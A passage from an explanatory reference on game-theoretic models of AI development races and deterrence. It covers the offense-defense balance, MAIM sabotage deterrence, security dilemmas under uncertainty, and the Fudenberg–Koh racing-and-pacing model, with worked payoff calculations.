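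| Expected zero days | 0 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 |

At first, better search helps the attacker because the two sides tend to find different flaws. As search improves further, the defender finds most of them, leaving few gaps. The model of a ground invasion shows a similar pattern. Small armies leave weak points that an attacker can overwhelm, but a large enough defending army can hold the whole front. Partly because of the cost, France had not extended the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, and in 1940 Germany went around it.

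AI could move cyber conflict along this curve by making both sides better at finding flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this to help attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run, other things being equal. Defenders would benefit sooner if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws. But in the simple model, no new flaws appear during the search, and a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it. If AI also helps people write flawed software faster, or if organisations are slow to install fixes, the dangerous middle period could last much longer.

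The pattern doesn't hold for every weapon. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping a missile, then on average 50 out of 100 missiles get past 100 interceptors, and 500 out of 1,000 get past 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could put enough interceptors in the air to block every path, since the interceptors would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might be able to do it because they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn. On attribution, they mention Jon Lindsay's suggestion that the effort needed to hide a cyberattack and the effort needed to trace it may scale in a way that ultimately favours defenders.

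But better defence can weaken deterrence. A missile shield that couldn't stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles a rival had left after a first strike. A greater offensive advantage can also leave states better off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has a moderate one, because in the second case they pay for large arsenals and any war is large too. A high offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be shorter and less costly, though even a short war would be disastrous if the weapons could destroy a country within hours.

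### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang focus mainly on *superintelligence*, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that controlled it alone might develop weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless, so the rivals would have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of sabotage to deter any state from seeking dominance, a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

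Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think the threat is real because frontier AI needs data centres that are too large and too hot to put underground easily, security at most labs is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They propose that states agree on a set of escalating responses, starting with mild interference. They also single out "intelligence recursion" (fully autonomous AI research and development) as an activity worth deterring.

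The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but the proposal requires AI projects to be vulnerable to attack, whereas nuclear deterrence requires weapons that can survive one. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

They also answer several critics. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, object that a state that stops its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope. Suppose success is worth 100 to a state and the project costs 10. If losing the project is the only penalty, sabotage must work more than 90% of the time to make the attempt unprofitable. If sabotage also did 40 points of damage to other things the state values, a success rate of about 64% would be enough, but such an attack would be much more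 likely to start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. It can push that state towards less risky methods and make it spend money on protection that it would otherwise spend on research. They also doubt that a state would carry on regardless if it foresaw such a strong response. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that MAIM would make racing less attractive, but they don't show that a state would do better by not racing.

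Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that retaliation and attribution would be less reliable than they are with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM relies on pre-emption, so a state has reason to fear sabotage whether or not it can tell who did it. That addresses attribution, but pre-emption still requires rivals to detect the project in time. David Abecassis argues that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years, and that inspections could support earlier limits if necessary. If Abecassis is right, the problem is worse than the model's ten-round lag, because there may be no later rounds in which to punish anyone.

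Rehman and colleagues warn that poor intelligence could also lead a state to attack too early, and Jason Ross Arnold warns that a sudden advance could do the same. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this could happen but blame the race itself, which would tempt states to attack with or without MAIM. They have a point, but a norm that treated sabotage as legitimate self-defence could also make it easier to act on a false alarm. They draw a comparison with American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran is much weaker than the United States, whereas China could respond to sabotage in kind or with something worse.

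### When neither side is sure who has the advantage

In the calculations so far, everyone knows which game they are playing, but states facing a new technology may not. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) models two states that are slightly unsure whether offence or defence has the advantage. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if offence does and a stag hunt if defence does. Each state separately estimates which has the advantage, and by how much, with a small error.

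Suppose the stag hunt has payoffs of T = 2.5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so that a state should cooperate only if it is at least two-thirds confident that the other will. A state whose estimate strongly favours offence is sure that it faces a prisoner's dilemma, so it defects. Suppose also that there is a lowest estimate of defensive advantage at which either state would cooperate. A state with that estimate thinks there is an even chance that the other's is lower, in which case the other will defect. It is therefore at most 50% confident that the other will cooperate, so it defects too. The same argument applies to any estimate proposed as the lowest, so neither state ever cooperates.

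This holds even when both states are certain that they are in a stag hunt, and each is certain that the other is certain. A state can still be unsure what its rival thinks it believes. Acharya and Ramsay treat this chain of beliefs as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how their rivals see them.

In their examples, cooperation can survive if the confidence a state needs in the other's cooperation is below one half, regardless of the size of the error. External harm can do more damage here than in a game with known payoffs, because once it pushes the required confidence above one half, even slight doubt about the technology leaves mutual defection as the only equilibrium.

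Talking may not help either. Acharya and Ramsay show that in two of their examples, talking changes nothing if only one state can send messages, using any finite set of them. The same is true if both states can send messages but each has only two to choose from, provided that the loss from defecting on a cooperator is small enough. Each state wants the other to cooperate whatever it plans to do itself, so it has a reason to send a reassuring message even if it plans to defect. By contrast, talking could help in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race, where the players were unsure of each other's preferences.

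The model has only one round, so it leaves out retaliation. In its two simplest examples, every balance between offence and defence is also equally likely before the states make their estimates, which is a strong assumption for a technology they have studied for years. Acharya and Ramsay think their model fits the start of the First World War better than the start of the Second, when Germany wanted to overturn the existing order. They also suspect that costly signals would often succeed where talk fails. A joint test could also help if it clearly showed that defence had the advantage, because each state would then know what the other had seen.

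## Models of a race decided in one move

A race to build superintelligence may leave no later round in which to retaliate, so several theorists have modelled it as a game in which each side chooses only once. In these models, each side decides how careful to be, then one side wins, and its system is either safe or disastrous.

### Choosing how careful to be

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report published as a journal article in 2016. In its model, n teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

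A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the *enmity* between teams. At e = 0, teams don't care who succeeds, while at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Dropping all precautions adds only one point to a team's score, so recklessness matters less when μ is large and capabilities differ a lot.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's winning, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team also makes its AI more dangerous in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

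**s = μ/(en)**

and the teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the leader's lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ, so winning would be worth less than s − Δ to it. Losing is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to try as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e. If e is 1 and Δ is 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of a disaster is 60%.

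In an intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take more risks. With μ at 2, the formulas give these chances of a disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

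In this model, less enmity always reduces the danger, and the race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge, since more teams usually mean more danger. But more teams can be safer when each knows only its own capability and μ is high. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of a disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

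In this model, two teams can end up as badly off as in a prisoner's dilemma even though defection is not dominant. Suppose the teams know they are equally capable, and enmity is 1. If one chooses a safety level of 0.8, the other does best by choosing a level just below 0.8, which wins the race at almost no extra risk. Dropping all its precautions would be worse, so its best choice depends on what the first team does. But once it is undercut, the first team has a reason to go slightly lower still, and the only equilibrium is for both to take no precautions.

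In this model, a disaster is never worse than the worst defeat. When enmity is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, so it has no reason to accept defeat to avoid a disaster. At lower enmity, a team would rather lose than cause a disaster.

### Hidden capabilities and luck

The result that knowledge is dangerous depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. Two states compete as before, but a lead only makes victory more likely, by an amount that depends on a number called *decisiveness*. If one state's score is 0.15 higher, it wins 54% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 82% of the time when it is 10, and almost always when it is 50. The older model is the case in which decisiveness is infinite.

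If the states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less when they are far apart, but when they are close, each cuts safety drastically to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise, a race is safer when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own.

Whether AI developers should reveal their progress may therefore depend on how reliably a small lead turns into victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology builds on an existing one. That might describe AI if progress comes mainly from scaling up known methods, but might not if superintelligence needs an idea that anyone could discover by chance.

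They also relax the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. The more the eventual loser's carelessness adds to the danger, the riskier the race becomes, because safety is then a public good and each state benefits from the other's precautions without having to take them itself.

A more recent paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), examines how many firms should share an industry's resources. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do. When more firms share the same total, they put more of it into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster if it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms in the model race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. So racing doesn't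 show that companies expect to benefit from reaching AGI.

### Pausing or racing

Governments debating a moratorium choose between pausing and racing, which is a cruder choice than how careful to be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this choice for two states. In the model, superintelligence is completely safe if a state pauses before building it, but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if a state races and wins. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

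Four quantities determine what the states do:

- the *capability gap* between the frontrunner and the laggard;
- the *winner's advantage* W, from 0 if losing safely is as good as winning safely to 1 if the winner takes everything;
- the *cost of uncontrolled superintelligence* C, measured in units of a safe win;
- *technological uncertainty* σ, which makes the race more of a lottery.

Roussel and colleagues, unlike Armstrong and colleagues, let a catastrophe be worse than any defeat. Their payoffs are 1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a safe loss and −C for a catastrophe. The speed advantage from racing, B, is the risk divided by σ, so B is 1 when both are 0.15.

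Suppose the states are equally capable, W is 1 and B is 1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win. If one races alone, its chance of finishing first rises to 73%, but it loses control in 15% of the cases where it finishes first. That leaves a 62% chance of a safe win and an 11% chance of catastrophe. Racing alone therefore raises the chance of a safe win by about 12 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 11. It stops being worthwhile once a catastrophe is about 1.1 times as bad as a safe win is good.

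The same comparison works for unequal states. Let q be the frontrunner's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and let q′ be its chance when it races alone. A race is safe with probability s, here 0.85. If both states pause, the frontrunner can expect

q + (1 − q)(1 − W).

If it races alone, it can expect

q′[s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − q′)(1 − W).

The first is at least as large as the second when

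C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − q/q′) − 1.

In this model, 1 − q/q′ equals (1 − q)(1 − e^(−B)), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and no longer enmity. The frontrunner therefore pauses beside a pausing rival if

**C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − q)(1 − e^(−B)) − 1.**

At parity this is (1/0.15) × 0.5 × 0.632 − 1, or about 1.11. The formula agrees with the one in the paper's appendix.

If the rival is racing, the threshold is much higher. A state that pauses alone has a 27% chance of a safe win, compared with 42.5% if it races too, but it lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 11%. It gives up almost 16 points of one to remove 4 points of the other, so it pauses only if C is at least 3.87. (The appendix misprints a step in deriving this second threshold, but its final formula is right.)

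The table shows how the game changes with C. The last column shows how confident a state must be that the other will pause before it does better by pausing too, based on the stag hunt formula given earlier in this reference.

| C | T − R | P − S | Game | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.12 | +0.16 | Prisoner's dilemma | None is enough |
| 1 | +0.01 | +0.12 | Prisoner's dilemma | None is enough |
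| 1.5 | −0.04 | +0.10 | Stag hunt | 69% |
| 2 | −0.10 | +0.08 | Stag hunt | 43% |
| 3 | −0.21 | +0.04 | Stag hunt | 14% |
| 5 | −0.43 | −0.05 | Cooperation dominant | 0% |

Two equally capable states both race if C is low (Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Preemption) and both pause if C is high (Safe Harmony). If C is in between, they have a trust problem (Trust), in which mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria. In the fourth outcome, Subversion, only the laggard races, which can occur only if there is a capability gap.

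For example, suppose the frontrunner wins 80% of the time when both states make the same choice, and W and B are still 1. Its chance of winning is then high enough that it would rather pause if the laggard paused, even if C were zero. The laggard would pause alongside a pausing frontrunner only if C were at least 2.37. Both states race when C is below 0.95, only the laggard races when C is between 0.95 and 2.37, and both pause when C is above 2.37.

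When C is below 0.95, racing is dominant for the laggard but not for the frontrunner, which races only because the laggard does. An agreement that reliably restrained the laggard would therefore stop both. Laggards may also have reasons to hold back that this model leaves out. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy risky technologies. In its model, a laggard that isn't very capable, or that has only a moderate rivalry with the leader, doesn't use such a technology unless it catches up.

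### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Theorists disagree about which of these games describes the race between the United States and China. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), uses an even simpler model. Two countries each choose a baseline pace of development or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, x. Both countries also lose c if either accelerates.

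The two gaps are then

T − R = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

P − S = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, accelerating adds 2 points to a country's expected reward. If c is 1, both gaps are positive and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, the temptation gap is −1 and the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Despite the report's title, they leave open which of these games describes the real race.

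The cost c appears only in the temptation gap, because once one country has accelerated, both suffer c whatever the other does. A country in this model would therefore never hold back alone, however terrible the catastrophe. A state in Roussel and colleagues' model would hold back alone if C were high enough, because a careful state that wins prevents the catastrophe. Cooperation could therefore become dominant in their model but not in this one. The difference depends on whether one careful developer can make the outcome safer when its rival is careless.

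Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a *trust dilemma*, another name for the stag hunt. They start from the assumptions of those who advocate racing: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and states are well informed and care most about their own survival. If so, a state that raced alone would be in great danger. A nuclear-armed rival might attack the project before it was finished. The state might lose control of a system that, by assumption, could defeat a superpower's armed forces. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the system might be able to seize power at home.

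Each of these dangers lowers T, the payoff from racing while the other side holds back. If they bring T below R, a state that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to build superintelligence. (The payoffs that Katzke and Futerman print would actually make cooperation dominant. Two entries appear to be the wrong way round, and swapping them gives T = 2, R = 10, P = 1 and S = 0, the stag hunt that their text describes.)

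With those payoffs, a state would need to be only 11% confident in the other's restraint, which fits their claim that verification could be far from perfect. But another of their examples requires much more trust. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as extinction, they will build their own. They would hold back only if they were more than 90% confident that China would too. Both examples describe a trust dilemma, but an agreement would be far harder to reach in the second.

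People who call the race a prisoner's dilemma must hold that T is greater than R. The usual arguments for a race, whether between states or companies, don't address this. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, sums up the popular case as the belief that if we don't build it, they will, and that this would be worse. *Against racing to AGI* lists four assumptions that typically motivate racing, including that another actor is racing or is likely to. The American Enterprise Institute, quoted by Roussel and colleagues, argued against a moratorium by pointing out that the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a superintelligence roadmap with over $53 billion in investments.

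These are all reasons to think that P is greater than S, which Katzke and Futerman accept. Albert Einstein's later view of the atomic bomb had the same structure. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote him saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to develop one. He was in a stag hunt and had misjudged what the other side would do, though the US government may have seen the race differently.

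Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on assumptions about what governments want and how quickly AI's advantages arrive. A government that wanted dominance as well as survival would value racing alone more highly. And if AI gives its leading developer a large advantage that builds up gradually, rivals have less reason to attack and the developer has more time to notice that it is losing control, so T could easily stay above R. The race could then be a prisoner's dilemma for most AI development and a stag hunt for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman do think that states could agree not to build superintelligence but probably couldn't agree to control AI in general, because limits on a technology with so many civilian uses would be hard to verify.

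*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the winner gains a large advantage and players deploy early however large the shared catastrophe would be. For racing to be dominant in the RAND model however large the catastrophe, c would have to disappear from the temptation gap as well as the fear gap, which could happen if each state thought the catastrophe was equally likely whatever it did. By contrast, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse and proliferation, and concludes that they could create conditions for cooperation.

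Returns collected before AGI arrives can also change the outcome. Abraham and colleagues consider countries that fix their pace at the start and collect a return in every round until AGI arrives. In the example with c at 1, suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. Mutual caution then becomes an equilibrium if the baseline pace brings in at least 0.11 points more per round than accelerating alone would. For AI companies, however, these returns may well favour speed.

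### Why the thresholds are not forecasts

Nobody has measured C, W or σ, and small changes in them can change the game. In the example at parity, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the threshold from 1.11 to 0.47. If W stayed at 1 and the race gave the same speed advantage but carried a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%, the threshold would be 5.3. A government with a C of 3 would then be in a prisoner's dilemma instead of a stag hunt.

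Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. They report that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, and that between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of very bad outcomes. Fifteen percent is a reasonable guess from such answers, but the answers are forecasts of how AI will turn out overall, and the model needs the extra risk that comes from racing instead of pausing.

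Some of the model's optimism about a moratorium also comes from its assumptions. If both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, with the same chance of winning as in a mutual race and no risk. Both therefore always prefer pausing together to racing together, which makes a deadlock impossible. Someone who expected a long pause to postpone great benefits, or to let a third country catch up, would dispute the assumption that a joint pause has no downside. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one state always wins in their formulas, so σ actually measures how much luck there is in the race.

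The models above also assume that the risk falls on everyone, whereas *To regulate or not* (2019), which follows a population of developers over many rounds, assigns it only to those who ignore safety. A real accident could harm only those developers or everyone, depending on how far its effects spread.

Even accurate values might not predict what governments do, because leaders act on the risks they perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of a catastrophe is rising. They point to a poll in which 61% of Americans thought that AI threatens humanity, and to the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. This is evidence of growing concern, but C measures how bad a catastrophe would be relative to winning and losing the race. If leaders come to fear a rival's victory as much as they fear losing control, C could stay the same while both fears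 grow.

Each government also has to judge how the other sees the risk. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries make the same assessment, and they think real countries would need ways to share information and verify each other's commitments. In Acharya and Ramsay's examples, slight doubt could destroy cooperation if each state needed to be more than 50% confident in the other. In Roussel and colleagues' model at parity, a state needs that much confidence when C is below about 1.85. If the same reasoning applies, two governments could still race even if both had a C well above 1.11 and preferred a mutual pause.

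## A model of racing and pacing over time

Developers can change speed during a race and react when a rival does, but the one-move models leave this out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia, includes these changes in a model of two firms. In that model, only racing can last when the risk of disaster is low, and only pacing can last when it is high. Either can last when the risk is in between.

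### How the model works

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability grows at that speed. The *safety threshold* is the highest capability that is still safe, and safety research raises it at a fixed speed g below 1. A firm that races goes at speed 1, while one that paces goes at speed g to stay on the threshold.

If the leading firm goes above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The *hazard* is the rate at which the disaster strikes, so a hazard of 0.01 per month means about a 1% chance each month. The hazard depends only on how far the leader is above the threshold, and it may rise with that distance.

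A firm's profit grows at α times its own speed minus β times its rival's speed, where α is greater than β. Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. Each firm's profit grows at a rate of 1 if both race and 0.5 if both pace. If only one races, its profit grows at a rate of 1.5 and the other's doesn't grow. Both firms discount future profits at a rate r.

Because the hazard can rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it with a single number, the *effective hazard*. This is the constant hazard that would make an endless race worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard. It gives less weight to later dangers, because the firms discount the future and may not survive long enough to face them.

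### Why there are two cutoffs

| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

These results are for *Markov perfect equilibria*, in which each firm's speed depends only on current capabilities and the threshold. Each firm's strategy is also a best reply to the other firms' strategies from any position the firms could be in.

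The lower cutoff comes from the case of two equally capable firms pacing on the threshold. If one starts to race, the other sees this at once and races too, so neither gains a lead. Both firms' profits then grow at α − β instead of g(α − β), which is faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the effective hazard is smaller than this difference, a firm gains by racing even though the other follows. Both firms then prefer racing together to pacing together, so they are in a deadlock.

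The upper cutoff comes from considering a firm on the threshold with a small lead over a rival that always races. If the leader paces, it avoids all risk until the rival catches up, but its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally whether the leader races or paces. If the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, the leader gains by slowing down alone for a while, so endless racing is no longer an equilibrium.

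The cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth and still suffers from its rival's growth. If both slow down, each firm's restraint makes up for part of the other's loss.

Statements by AI executives suggest that they are above the lower cutoff. *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), recounts that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so," and Amodei agreed. Taken at face value, their answers mean that they prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. They don't show whether the executives are above the upper cutoff, where a leader would slow down without waiting for anyone.

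### A leader that might slow down

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh set r = 3 and choose a rising hazard with an effective value of 0.9, so both racing and pacing are equilibria. The leader starts on the threshold with a capability of 0.2, and its rival starts at 0.1. If the leader paces and the rival races, the rival catches up in 0.2 units of time.

Suppose the rival always races. If the leader races too, its future profits are worth 1/(r − α + β + 0.9) = 1/2.9, or 0.3448 times its initial profit flow. If it paces until the rival catches up, its profit stays flat for 0.2 units of time, and profits over that period are worth 0.1504. It then joins a race worth 0.3448, which is multiplied by a discount factor of 0.5488. The total is 0.3396, so the leader does slightly better by racing from the start.

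Now suppose the rival will pace once it has caught up. Mutual pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 0.4, so the slowdown is worth 0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.4 = 0.3699, which is better than racing. These figures imply that the leader does better by slowing down if it thinks the chance that the rival will reciprocate is above about 17%, a threshold that isn't in the paper. The leader needs so little trust because it gives up only a small lead and can start racing again as soon as it sees that the rival won't slow down.

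A larger lead makes restraint harder. With a constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that a leader on the threshold will race forever if it is more than about 0.29 ahead, even if it is certain that the rival would eventually pace. It would have to wait too long for the benefits of mutual restraint.

In the pacing equilibrium, the trailing firm therefore always races to catch up, partly because a smaller gap makes the leader more willing to wait. An observer who saw only the trailing firm might think cooperation had failed, even though both firms were following the cooperative strategy.

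Firms can also become unwilling to cooperate if they race for too long. Suppose two equally capable firms are already above the threshold. They can pause until safety research catches up, but they earn less during the pause and are still at risk. With a constant hazard of 0.9, they prefer to race forever if they are more than about 0.06 above the threshold, a distance that two racing firms would cover in about 0.12 units of time. A higher hazard gives them more reason to pause, and at 1.2 the limit rises to about 0.09.

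### What greater leverage does

To see whether racing is a dominant strategy, suppose that the firms start level on the threshold and each makes one permanent choice between racing and pacing. The paper doesn't analyse this simplified game, but its assumptions are enough to calculate the payoffs. The table uses the same α, β, g and r as before, with constant hazards.

| Hazard | T | R | P | S | Game |
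|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.556 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.303 | Deadlock |
| 0.9 | 0.417 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.256 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.2 | 0.370 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.238 | Stag hunt |

The game changes at two cutoffs, hazards of 0.5 and 1. Between them, racing is dominant if the firms can't react to each other, so pacing can last only if they can. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, racing is a best reply to any fixed path the rival might follow.

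Above the upper cutoff, mutual racing is still an equilibrium in the simplified game. If two firms start level and one races, the other can't reduce the risk by pacing, because the risk depends only on the leader. Mutual racing isn't an equilibrium in the full model because a Markov perfect equilibrium requires each firm's strategy to be a best response even when one firm has a lead it could give up.

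In terms of leverage, α measures private gain and the hazard measures shared harm. β is closest to external harm, because it measures how much one firm's progress costs the other. Fudenberg and Koh show how the hazard, g and r affect the equilibria, but the effects of α and β have to be inferred from the cutoffs. With a constant hazard, they are straightforward:

- A higher α raises both cutoffs and so favours racing. If α rises from 2 to 3, the cutoffs rise to 1 and 1.5, and at a hazard of 0.9 only racing can last.
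- A higher hazard favours pacing, because it leaves the cutoffs where they are and may carry the firms past them.
- A higher β lowers only the lower cutoff, which widens the region where both racing and pacing are equilibria. If β rises from 1 to 1.5, that region runs from 0.25 to 1 instead of from 0.5 to 1.

The last result fits the earlier finding that external harm can't make defection dominant by itself. Here, external harm also gives both firms more to gain from avoiding a mutual race. If α, β and the hazard all double, the cutoffs double too, so the firms stay in the same region.

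These inferences are less secure if the hazard rises with distance from the threshold. A higher α then raises the effective hazard as well as the cutoffs, because it gives more weight to the later, more dangerous part of the race. In the paper's example, raising α from 2 to 2.2 increases the effective hazard from 0.90 to about 0.94 and the upper cutoff from 1 to 1.1. The change still favours racing in this example, but it might not under other patterns of risk.

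Faster safety research always favours pacing in this model. With α = 2, β = 1 and a constant hazard of 0.9, only racing can last if g is below 0.1, and only pacing can last if g is above 0.55. Patience also favours pacing when the hazard rises during a race, because patient firms care more about the dangerous later stages, but it doesn't affect the cutoffs when the hazard is constant. Patience mattered more in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a defector had a whole round to profit before anyone retaliated.

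### Threats and other forms of cooperation

Firms might sustain pacing at lower hazards if they could punish each other for past conduct. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also study *subgame perfect equilibria*, in which strategies can depend on everything that has happened, but firms can only make threats they would actually carry out.

Threats can't lower the first cutoff. A firm that races gets at least the payoff of a mutual race whatever its rival does, so if it prefers that payoff to mutual pacing, no punishment can deter it. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, firms that both like mutual pacing at least as much as mutual racing can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any departure.

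This threat works only if a firm can speed up again. In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms race at full speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped can't restart. There is no safety research to wait for, and the hazard grows with the leading capability. Under the later paper's formula for profits, both firms would prefer to stop together once the hazard reached α − β, but they continue until it reaches α, even if each can immediately see the other stop. With α = 2 and β = 1, they stop at a hazard of 2, when both would have preferred to stop at 1. (This calculation combines the two papers and appears in neither.) A firm that stops early can't punish a rival that continues. Developers that want to deter each other from racing may therefore do better with a pause they can end than with a permanent commitment to stop.

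Fudenberg and Koh also show that low risk makes racing inevitable for firms that start level on the threshold if r plus the effective hazard is greater than (α² + β²)/(α − β). This condition is demanding. With α = 2 and β = 1, r has to be above 4.5. At r = 3, low risk still rules out steady pacing, but the theorem doesn't rule out other arrangements.

In one such arrangement, which can work at intermediate risk, the firms take turns, with one racing while the other waits. If the hazard is constant and r plus the hazard is less than α, taking turns can give both firms a higher payoff than pacing, for instance when r is 1.2 and the hazard is 0.6. But whichever firm races first goes above the safety threshold, so taking turns exposes everyone to a risk that pacing would avoid.

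The danger in an equilibrium is also limited, at least when r is greater than α and safety advances at more than half of racing speed. A firm can always pause and leave its rival in the lead. The rival then has its own reasons to avoid a disaster, which partly protects the firm that paused. Each firm can therefore guarantee itself a minimum payoff. Neither firm would accept less, so Fudenberg and Koh use that minimum to derive an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date.

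### When progress is hidden

In the model so far, each firm always sees its rival's capability. In practice, a developer may have a much better AI model in-house than the one it sells. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it, and rivals learn about the capability only when the firm deploys it.

A firm that secretly starts to race has L units of time before its rival can respond. By then it has a lead of L(1 − g), and the rival can't close the gap because both are now at full speed. With L at 0.61 and g at 0.5, the lead is about 0.3. If β is 1, the defector's profits are about 36% higher than in a level race, as long as there is no disaster.

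Pacing can last only if this advantage isn't worth the risk. For a constant hazard λ, the paper's condition simplifies to

**e^(−kL) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**, where k = r − α + gβ + λ.

The payoffs are the same as in the simplified game above. The condition for pacing to last has the same form as the condition for slow detection in a repeated game, with e^(−k) in place of the discount factor. Here are the longest lags at which pacing can last, calculated with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3.

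| Constant hazard | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest lag | 0 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.87 | No limit |

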